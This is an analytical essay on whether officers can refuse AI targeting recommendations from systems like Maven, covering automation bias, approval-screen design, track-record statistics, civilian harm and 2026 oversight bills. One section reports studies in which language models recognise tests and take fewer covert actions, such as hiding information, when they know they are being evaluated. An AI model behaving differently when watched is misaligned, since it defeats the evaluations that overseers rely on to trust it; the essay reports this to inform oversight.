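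People who faced the obstacles were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and explanation at once. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also smaller for people who enjoy mental effort less, who may have needed it most.

Later experiments mostly support having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Deciding first may therefore reduce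 automation bias while increasing algorithm aversion.

The radiologists who answered first did not take longer overall, so answering first may add less time than it seems. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in which the AI showed only part of its solution to a puzzle or a writing task. People over-relied on it less often than when they saw the whole answer.

Talbert proposes hiding the confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgment, which is a form of cognitive forcing. A targeting screen could also hide the label until the analyst has entered "store", "school" or "unclear". If the analyst's answer differed from the label, the software would show both to the approver. This would suit a building on a planned target list, for which thirty extra seconds hardly matter, but it would be useless to a Patriot operator with ten seconds to act. It would also not help if the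 image were out of date, unless the screen displayed the date as prominently as the image.

### One approval screen with three kinds of friction

Suppose a major has to review 100 recommendations to strike, 10 of which are wrong. After looking at the evidence, the major doubts 20 recommendations, including 8 of the wrong ones. Writing a reason takes two minutes. The table shows what happens if the screen requires a reason for refusing, for approving, or for both.

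| Reason required for | Writing time if the major acts on every doubt | Easier choice for a major in a hurry | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing only | 40 minutes | Approve | Letting doubtful strikes through |
| Approving only | 160 minutes | Refuse, or leave the target in the queue | Passing over sound targets |
| Both | 200 minutes | Neither | Pasting in stock phrases when the queue grows |

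With no friction, the major declines all 20 doubtful targets. Two wrongful strikes go ahead and 12 real targets escape. If a wrongful strike again does nine times the harm of a missed real target, the total harm is 2 × 9 + 12 = 30 units.

Now the screen requires a reason only for refusing. If the major drops half of the doubts regardless of their merit, six wrongful strikes go ahead and six real targets escape, totaling 60 units. But if the major drops only weak doubts, and still declines the eight wrong targets and just four real ones, the total falls to 22. Making refusal harder can therefore help or do a great deal of damage, depending on which doubts it discourages. The behavior of the Allegheny screeners suggests that people with good information of their own keep many of the right doubts. An officer under pressure from a superior may instead keep the doubts that are easiest to put into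 words, such as an old date, and drop a justified unease about something in the picture.

Requiring a reason for approving has the opposite effect, as a trial with doctors shows. Meeker and colleagues (2016) made some doctors write a justification whenever they prescribed antibiotics for an infection that did not call for them. The justification went into the patient's record, and if a doctor left the box empty, the record stated that none was given. The rate of inappropriate prescriptions fell from 23% to 5% among these doctors, compared with a fall from 24% to 13% among doctors without the prompt. Colleagues could later read the justification, unlike the active response in the warfarin trial.

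In the major's case, having to write a reason for each approval might expose one of the two remaining errors. One wrongful strike and 12 missed targets would then cause 21 units of harm. But if the major passed over ten more targets at random just to avoid the typing, nearly all of them would be real, and the harm would rise to about 38 units.

Requiring a reason for both decisions gives the major no incentive to choose one over the other, but it takes the most time. Two minutes is a small part of the 29 minutes that each target would have received on the first day in Iran with twenty approvers working in parallel, but it is more than the 86 seconds available to a single approver. The written reasons can also become as meaningless as the training certificates that US Army officers signed. A narrow question, such as what the officer checked besides the system's output, would be harder to answer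 with a stock phrase than a general request for reasons. The command could ask it only for targets near civilians or with old imagery, to limit the number of prompts.

The screen could let an officer postpone a strike on a fixed building for a set period, such as fifteen minutes, without giving a reason, whatever it requires for a final decision. Otherwise, an officer who only wants a new drone image has to justify the delay as fully as a rejection of the target.

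## How a good track record discourages refusal

Even when a screen makes refusing easy, an officer who has seen a system get several hundred targets right will seldom refuse the next one. This is partly because people check a reliable machine less closely, and partly because most doubts about a system that is rarely wrong are mistaken, even a good officer's. Even without pressure from superiors, then, a long run of correct recommendations can weaken an officer's practical ability to refuse. This matters less if the record is as good as it looks.

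### Reliability and vigilance

Much of this research builds on an experiment that used a simple flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand over four half-hour sessions while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures.

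The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the people in the constant group had a machine that was consistently poor. The result therefore doesn't establish that people check better machines less, though writers often read it that way. An officer might stop checking a mediocre system that had performed the same way for months.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently however reliable the automated routine was. Relieving approvers of other duties might therefore help, but it may not be enough. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people had to diagnose something and the machine's answer was complicated to check. Approving a target is much closer to diagnosis than to watching a gauge. Kahn and colleagues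 drew on this review when they argued that consistently accurate automation produces more over-reliance errors. The underlying literature is patchy, though, and few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with a control group.

A field experiment with recruiters tested the effect of AI accuracy more directly. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. According to Harvard's D3, a research institute, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, either with no AI or with one they knew to be about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Those with weaker AI were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. This is partly sensible, because someone with a 99% accurate adviser has less to gain from reading every CV.

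Experiments suggest people can also check an AI's work and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some misread the evidence of the fault, and others ran generic checks that could not have exposed it. An approver who opens a satellite image and confirms that it shows a large building has made the same kind of generic check.

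A good record is not the only cause of over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and gave 76 wrong answers. People who saw its answers still adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

### Catching rare errors

People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this among people who label data. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up only 10% of the items. Combining more people's judgments didn't reduce the misses in that condition, although it did in almost all the others.

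Whether adding reviewers helps a headquarters catch errors depends on how it combines their judgments. Suppose three analysts work independently and each misses 60% of the AI's wrong recommendations. If they decide by majority, they will miss about 65%, which is worse than one analyst alone. If a single objection is enough to trigger a check, they will miss only about 22%.

Reliable AI also makes it harder to keep reviewers motivated. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. This is because checking finds errors less often. If a careful check takes ten minutes and catches four errors in five, an analyst will find an error about every two hours when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only about every 21 hours when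 it is wrong 1% of the time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that even motivated reviewers can handle only a limited amount of work.

Armed forces could plant errors among an AI's recommendations so that analysts encounter errors more often. Airport security services project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert. If a command added 50 planted errors to 1,000 recommendations that contained ten real ones, analysts would face an error in about one case in 18 instead of one in 100. The command would have to make certain that nobody could strike a planted target, and reviewing the extra cases would take time, so the method suits a deliberate target list better than air defence.

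### Why most doubts are wrong

Suppose an officer judges strike recommendations well, doubting 80% of the wrong ones but only 10% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens when a very accurate system and a weaker one make 1,000 recommendations each.

| | System wrong 1% of the time | System wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations the officer doubts | 8 | 80 |
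| Correct recommendations the officer doubts | 99 | 90 |
| Share of doubts that are justified | 7.5% | 47% |

The officer is equally skilled in both columns. With the better system, however, a superior who checks the officer's doubts will find about twelve groundless ones for every valid one. The officer will seem to show algorithm aversion despite having spotted eight of the ten errors. A command that rated officers by how often their objections proved right would therefore punish those who worked with the best software. For half of their objections to prove right with the better system, this officer would have to doubt fewer than one in 100 correct recommendations.

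After a dozen checks that found nothing, an officer will feel that the next doubt is less worth raising. If raising doubts would have caught eight out of ten errors, an officer who stops raising them will let all ten through.

A doubt that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. If a wrongful strike does nine times the harm of a missed one, then under the threshold formula an officer should decline when the chance of error is above 10%. At 7.5%, an officer who has to choose immediately between striking and refusing should strike. Refusing outright would be right only if a wrongful strike did more than about 12 times the harm, which is plausible if a missed strike would spare an empty truck and a wrongful one would hit a building that may be full of families.

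The officer can usually also wait for a check. If the check would catch four errors in five, waiting is better than striking at once, even with a 50% chance of losing the target. So the officer should nearly always ask for a check before striking a fixed building, though it will probably find no error.

If the system has recommended holding fire, the same calculation supports following that recommendation. On the same estimate of harm, a doubt would need to be justified 90% of the time to warrant overruling the system, far more often than 7.5% or even 47%.

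#### Specific doubts and shared doubts

The 7.5% applies to doubts in general. A patrol's report that families have moved into a building is much stronger evidence than a feeling that the picture looks odd. If officers receive such reports for half of the wrong targets and only one in 200 of the correct ones, a target with such a report has about a 50% chance of being wrong, even though the system errs only 1% of the time. If an officer gives the specific reason for a doubt, a superior can judge the doubt on its merits.

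A recommendation is also much more likely to be wrong if several officers doubt it independently. For officers as good as the one in the table, the chance that it is wrong rises from 7.5% when one doubts it to about 39% when two do and about 84% when three do.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists read X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. On 86 occasions, at least five of them contradicted the AI, and they were right on 76 of those. In 52 of these the AI had missed a fracture, and in the other 24 it had reported one that wasn't there. The radiologists could examine the X-rays for themselves, whereas three officers who have all read the same one-line summary share its mistakes, so their agreement adds little. The radiologists also agreed with one another more when they used the AI, which could make their agreement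 less informative.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose staff have verified 300 of a system's recommendations and found no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be about 5% (0.99^300). By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the highest error rate still plausible after a clean record is three divided by the number of cases. Staff would need about 3,000 verified cases without an error to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

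A 1% error rate produces many wrong targets in a large campaign. It would have meant about 130 among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran.

A short run of correct advice is weak evidence of reliability, though it may persuade people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment in which wrong advice sharply lowered radiologists' accuracy. The supposed AI first gave ten correct suggestions to establish its credibility. Ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, and 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced readers lost less accuracy than novices. All the readers saw the opening run, so the design cannot show how much it contributed to the drop.

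The calculation also holds only if the 300 cases are independent and typical of the cases to come. Three hundred images of the same armoured column amount to little more than a single test. If 290 of the cases were tanks and ten were buildings, the record is almost no evidence of the system's accuracy on buildings.

### Who checked the outcomes

A track record is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and a damage assessment can easily miss a labeling error. It may confirm that a missile destroyed the intended building without establishing that the building was military. Maven itself can review damage reports, so unless someone looks for other evidence, a strike on a wrongly labeled building could be counted as a success.

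A 2019 strike in Syria shows how this might happen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost his right arm, said he and the two friends killed in the strike were farm workers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat was telling the truth, the detection led to a wrongful strike that official records probably do not count as one.

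Even a mistake the military admits may not become part of an AI system's track record. In February 2024 a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The strike was one of a series on more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to find the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When reporters for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, and then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

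Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select the target. If that is still the practice, nobody can use them to calculate Maven's error rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has begun to put a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The notice would help if it stayed with the target through to the strike and any later inquiry.

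#### Maven's published accuracy

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are old and mostly low. Just Security reports that in early testing the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. In her March 2026 book on the programme, the journalist Katrina Manson writes that the first models were below 30% accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%.

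Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what Maven can do now. They also cover only object recognition, and whether a recommendation to strike is right depends on more than that. No error rate for Maven's current recommendations appears to be public. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained operators do, a standard early Maven would not have met when identifying tanks.

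#### Civilian harm in Somalia

Casualty counts are another way to look for the effect of AI. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before and after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the study in *The Intercept*. The last row is calculated from those counts.

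| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase, and more deaths per strike account for the rest. The earlier period had so few strikes that the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could well be chance.

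The study does not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The declaration loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the rule changes.

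The headline of Shabibi (2026) is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, but the subtitle makes the more cautious claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published response contains no figures. If an officer in Somalia had doubts about a target, neither the officer nor a superior who wanted the strike could have settled them by pointing to Maven's record.

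### When the record stops applying

A system with an accurate record of good performance can still do badly in new conditions. Snow and dense foliage reduced Maven's accuracy in Ukraine, and Airwars reports that its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. A system tested on an army with tanks may do badly against fighters whose pickup trucks look like those of civilians. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence, which would reveal some of these failures before officers had to catch them.

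Sometimes a single place changes while the software and the terrain stay the same. The military label on the school in Minab was presumably accurate until a fence separated the building from the base. Each earlier review that left the label unchanged may have made it look more trustworthy.

Deception is harder to allow for than bad weather. The 300-case calculation assumes that future errors will be accidents and will occur at the old rate, but an enemy who learns what the system mistakes for a rocket launcher can build dozens of decoys, or park a real launcher where the system is likely to classify it as a bus. The error rate can then rise from 1% to a much higher level within days. An officer who sees several similar odd recommendations should trust the old record less and consider whether someone is causing them deliberately.

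#### A new model under the same name

The software can also change while the product's name and screen stay the same. The language models working in Maven have come from both Anthropic and xAI, and the Pentagon also has a contract with OpenAI. An officer who learned in 2025 which of Maven's summaries to trust was partly learning how one company's language model behaved. Those lessons may not apply to another company's model, although the track record of unchanged parts of the system, such as an image detector, still applies.

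Staff could rerun old cases with known outcomes through the new model and look for differences before anyone relied on it. This is quick, but it would miss errors on kinds of target absent from the old cases. Checking fresh cases takes longer. Secretary Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. To reach 300 verified cases in that time, a force would have to check ten a day and find no errors. Until then, approvers at least need to know the date of the last model change, since an officer unaware of the change will go on trusting the old record.

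#### Models that detect a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. This concern applies more to the language models in a targeting system than to its image detectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. In an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*).

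No public evidence shows a model in a military targeting system behaving differently when it recognises a test. But military tests may be easy to recognise, because they use old operations, invented place names and tidy files. A model that pointed out gaps in the intelligence during a trial might do so less often in a real campaign. Its 300 error-free test cases would then be weak evidence of its error rate on live targets, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

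Evaluators can reduce the problem by running a new model alongside the existing system during real operations, hiding its output from the officers who approve strikes, and checking its recommendations against later intelligence. They can also mix solved cases in with live ones, using current dates and realistic names. If the model does noticeably worse on live cases than on equally difficult test cases, its test record should not count against an officer who doubts it.

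## Rules that make refusal affordable

An officer with good reason to distrust a system's record may still approve its recommendations if the personal consequences of refusing would be too severe. Armed forces already have some vetoes that people use without much fear. Several of the rules behind them, though not designed for AI, would suit an officer who doubts a machine's advice.

### The red card

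When several countries fight an air campaign together, each government lends its aircraft to a coalition commander but keeps final authority over their use. It usually sends an officer, called the red card holder, to the coalition's operations centre who can keep its forces out of any strike that conflicts with its laws or policy. The coalition commander cannot overrule the holder's refusal and does not write the holder's evaluation.

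The 2003 Iraq war shows how such national authority can reach individual pilots. Australia sent 14 F/A-18 Hornets, which flew under Australian rules of engagement. Squadron Leader Daryl Pudney, one of the pilots, said in 2004 that they had broken off attacks when the target did not match the intelligence in their briefing. Australian press reports said this happened on up to 40 bombing runs, in a campaign in which the Hornets dropped 122 bombs. There is no public record of any of the pilots being punished. The refusals did not stop their squadron commander, Mel Hupfeld, from receiving the Distinguished Service Cross or becoming head of the Australian air force in 2019.

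Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, a British officer, relied on similar backing in June 1999, after Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina in Kosovo. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces, wanted to block the runways to keep out Russian reinforcements. Jackson refused, telling him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." The British government supported Jackson, who later became head of the British Army.

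A red card doesn't give its holder better information. In June 2015 a Dutch red card holder let Dutch F-16s bomb an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American information.

The red card stops one country from taking part, but it may not stop the strike, because the coalition commander can offer the target to someone else's aircraft. This makes the refusal easier for the coalition to tolerate, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule for a single headquarters. Suppose each approver independently declines 80% of wrong recommendations. A wrong recommendation has a 20% chance of getting past one approver, but a 49% chance if the commander can try three in turn. The refusal and the reason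 for it must therefore stay attached to the target, so that the next approver sees both.

The backing of a second government is the hardest part to copy. A US major who declines a US general's target has no other government to call, and the general's colleagues will read the major's personnel file.

### Calling a halt

On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe must call "cease fire", whatever their rank, and everybody stops shooting. The Air Force has a similar call for training flights, "knock it off". Any pilot in a mock dogfight can make it, for instance after losing sight of another aircraft. The others stop manoeuvring and acknowledge the call, and they discuss the reasons after landing.

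Like the red card, these calls belong to a particular person, who doesn't have to find a superior or persuade a majority first. That person needs to give little or no justification at the time. Stopping also leaves everyone in a safe, or at least recoverable, position. And the organisation expects people to stop things. A private who notices a child walking onto a range and says nothing has broken the rule, and has more to explain than one who makes the call.

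A headquarters could adopt all of this for a building on a planned target list, since the building will still be there after a pause, but not for a missile approaching a ship. Exceptions for imminent threats are necessary, but people can invoke them wrongly. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Kandahar saw gunfire below and asked for permission to shoot back. Controllers told him to hold fire. He declared self-defence and dropped a bomb, which killed four Canadian soldiers on a training range. The Air Force later found him guilty of dereliction of duty and fined him.

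Permission to stop does not guarantee that people will use it either. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing to try again. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews did so on only about 3% of approaches that broke the airlines' own limits, such as those on speed. Most of the other approaches ended in safe landings, which presumably taught the crews that continuing was fine. Officers who have watched a system get hundreds of targets right may learn the same lesson, even when the rules make it easy to refuse.

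### Reporting without punishment

Unlike a halt call, which helps at the moment of decision, a reporting system affects what happens afterwards. The best-known reporting system followed the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

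The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had reason not to report their errors to it. In 1976 it therefore arranged for NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details, looks for patterns and issues warnings. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, but the FAA may still find that a violation occurred.

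The protection excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and it doesn't cover pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports have led to clearer procedures and alerts about particular airports and equipment. The reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. Nobody knows how much the system contributed to the fall in accidents since 1976.

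An exact military copy would do more for an officer who had approved a bad target by mistake than for one who had refused a good one, because refusing is deliberate. If the spared fighters then killed four soldiers, the case would also be closer to an accident than to a near miss, so the officer would lose protection when it mattered most. The copy would still be useful for correct refusals, which now leave almost no record. A report that an officer had stopped a strike on a mislabelled clinic could warn other headquarters and give the officer something to cite later.

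The US services already do part of this for accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services cannot use statements made under that promise for discipline. A separate inquiry collects the evidence for any punishment. But a strike that never took place is not an accident, so nothing prompts an investigation of it.

### What the bills of 2026 would do for a refuser

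Most of the 2026 bills on military AI concentrate on autonomous weapons, but some would also affect an officer who declines a recommendation.

#### Verification by another source

The House bill that Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced would probably help an approver most directly. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, except in missile defence. An approver without such a source would be obeying the law by waiting, even if a general wanted a faster decision.

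Checking targets takes substantial but manageable work. Spending half an hour on each of the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days in Iran would have taken 6,500 hours, or about 22 analysts working eight hours every day. The opening day would have required many more analysts, or checks that began earlier.

Verification from a non-AI source can be wrong too. The false label on the school in Minab came from a database that people had failed to update. If an AI had nominated the building, the old entry might have counted as verification. A stricter rule would require a recent source that the system had not already used.

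#### A named commander

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Adam Schiff, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed. This might make the commander more willing to decline a strike. Under the threshold formula, if superiors blame a wrong refusal four times as heavily as a wrong strike, quadrupling the blame for a wrong strike would lower the threshold for declining from 0.80 to 0.50.

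But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain with command over the system. If a whole theatre uses the software, that could be a general who never saw the target. The major who did see it would gain little, except perhaps a superior with more reason to listen. The general would have "ultimate discretion", so he could overrule the major.

Two of the bill's design rules might matter more to the major. The first would require systems to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of their data, so a warning that the imagery was old would give the major a specific reason to wait. The second would require a system that could not stay within its assigned limits to end the engagement until people had reviewed it, which would make stopping the default.

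Schiff's bill covers AI that recommends targets, but only in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. It defines semi-autonomous systems to include those that cue potential targets to operators. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Maven counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system.

#### Overrides, training and reports

Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would require ways for commanders and operators to intervene in or terminate the use of force. Two qualifications weaken this requirement, which applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". An override also stops a weapon that is already acting, whereas an approver in a consent design can already stop a strike by withholding a click, and hesitates to do so for reasons an override doesn't address.

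The training rules could be more useful, because an officer who can still interpret an image without help is better able to question a recommendation and defend that doubt. Kelly would have the Pentagon regularly test whether operators can identify targets and assess threats manually, and retrain them when the software changes.

The bill would also create a repository of AI incidents modelled on aviation reporting. It would include cases in which a system selected a target that conflicted with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so some correct refusals would be recorded. The Pentagon would have to require these reports, whereas NASA's system relies on volunteers and anonymity. Under the bill, officials would follow the aviation model "to the extent practicable", but the bill includes no promise of immunity for people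 who report.

The extra review of uncertain outputs in Kirsten Gillibrand's bill could make some delays routine. According to Just Security, a bill from Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI affects skills and performance, find the jobs in which those effects matter most, and work out when AI degrades human abilities. This research would not protect anybody now, but it could produce useful evidence later, especially if the researchers also asked officers whether they felt able to refuse.

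### Whether any bill protects the refuser from reprisal

Kelly's bill comes closest to protecting refusal. It would let operators report concerns "without fear of reprisal" about a system's reliability or the adequacy of its interface. The clause would protect an officer's report that the software kept mistaking tractors for rocket launchers, but not the same officer's later refusal to strike a tractor. None of the other bills that Just Security compares appears to go further.

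Existing law has a similar limit. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation against service members who tell Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command about violations of law or serious dangers. It might protect an officer who told a colonel that a strike would be illegal, but the officer would find it much harder to use if the colonel later gave them a lower rating for being slow. The Senate's defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), would change whistleblower protections, but its table of contents lists that section among general personnel rules, far from the sections on AI.

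### Where the proposals stand

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any of these rules to become law. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted Kelly's amendment in June and approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the final bill because of its cost and a lack of transparency.

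The committee's text draws on most of the Senate proposals. Besides the incident repository, it includes risk-based levels of human judgment, regulations to keep an accountable human chain of command, and training for personnel on their ability to question, override or disengage an AI's outputs. Such training comes close to telling officers that the force expects refusals. Just Security's description of the text does not mention Kelly's reprisal clause, so it is unclear whether the clause survived.

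The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) shows that a vote to open debate failed 50–46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes needed. The last action it lists is a procedural motion on July 27. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing a bill from the full House with one from the Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong rules in the final version. No final law appears to exist as of early December, though the two chambers often agree on a compromise in December or January.

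The House version is less detailed but would close an important gap, because the current Pentagon directive on autonomy probably doesn't cover software that only advises. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision for guidelines on AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, including target development and the choice of weapons. The updated policy would have to address human intervention and training, but it would not have to protect people who intervene. Just Security does not list Beyer's verification rule among the House bill's provisions.

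### CSET's proposals

Commanders could adopt other measures without waiting for Congress. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends that they decide in advance when, where and in what context staff may use a decision support system. An officer could then decline a recommendation because it fell outside those limits. It is much easier to tell a general that the system isn't cleared for use in snow, for example, than to say you don't trust it.

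CSET also proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that units renew their certification regularly. A qualification gives a junior officer's doubts some weight. But these requirements could make refusal harder if examiners mainly rewarded speed, or if colleagues took the unit's certificate as proof that the system was right.

Another proposal is to appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit, who would report incidents to a higher authority and document both system flaws and user mistakes. This would give an analyst someone to approach besides the commander. The AI officer would need some independence from the commander. If the commander who wants more targets also writes the AI officer's evaluation, the AI officer may find it as hard to object as the analyst does.

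The table sets out what each measure would do for someone who declines a strike.

| Measure | Cost of refusing that it lowers | Cost or obstacle that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Red card | Blame and career damage, because the holder answers to another government | Poor information, and no equivalent within one country's forces |
| Halt call | The need to justify a doubt on the spot | The target may leave |
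| Reporting modelled on aviation | Punishment for admitting an honest mistake | Blame for a deliberate refusal that ends in deaths |
| Non-AI verification | Blame for waiting | The time it takes, and errors in the other source |
| Named commander | Some of a junior's blame for wrongly following | Pressure from that commander to approve |
| Override function | The time and effort of stopping a weapon | Blame and career damage |
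| Operator training | The difficulty of forming and defending a doubt | Blame and career damage |
| Study of effects on personnel | None at first | All of them |
| Limits on use set in advance | Blame for declining outside those limits | Doubtful cases within them |
| Responsible AI officer | Having to raise a doubt alone | A low rating from the commander |

Changes to the approval screen would help reduce the effort of refusing a recommendation, and training in how to challenge superiors would help officers object to someone of higher rank. Hardly any of these measures affects the risk that an officer who refuses will later get a lower performance rating, with the refusal never mentioned.

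### Objections

Commanders worry most about tempo. Michael Short, the American general who ran the Kosovo air war, complained afterward that individual allies could veto targets. A short hold is much less disruptive than a veto. Suppose twenty officers review 1,000 planned targets in a day and hold one in twenty for fifteen minutes. The holds total 750 minutes, or about 38 per officer, and the officers can review other targets in the meantime. Holds would be far more disruptive for moving targets, so a rule should treat those separately.

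Officers could also abuse a veto that needs no explanation. A timid officer could hold every target, and one who opposed the war could use holds to obstruct it. The airline figures suggest that people use such powers too little, but the comparison is loose because pilots are not under orders to attack anyone. A headquarters could allow each approver a few unexplained holds per shift and ask for a sentence of explanation for each hold after that. It should be careful about judging officers by their totals, because someone who holds five times as many targets as a colleague may be nervous or may be assigned all the targets with old photographs.

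The objection about command authority is harder to answer. A commander who is responsible for a mission needs the power to carry it out, and a subordinate's veto limits that power while leaving the commander responsible. Coalition commanders tolerate the red card because without it they would have no allied aircraft. An American general gets no such benefit from letting American majors refuse. A temporary hold avoids most of this problem because the general can still order the strike in his own name, with the doubt on record. The hold then protects the major from blame for the delay, but the people at the target are safe only if the general listens.

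The hold could come with a rule against reprisal that forbids superiors to count a good-faith halt against an officer. The rule should cover only halts. An officer who fires after a machine has advised waiting has also declined a recommendation, but deserves no special protection for it. Because a superior can lower a rating without giving the real reason, the force would have to look for reprisals in its own statistics. It could compare the later ratings and promotions of officers who had used holds with those of similar officers who had not. A large gap in one headquarters would be a good reason to ask its commander for an explanation.
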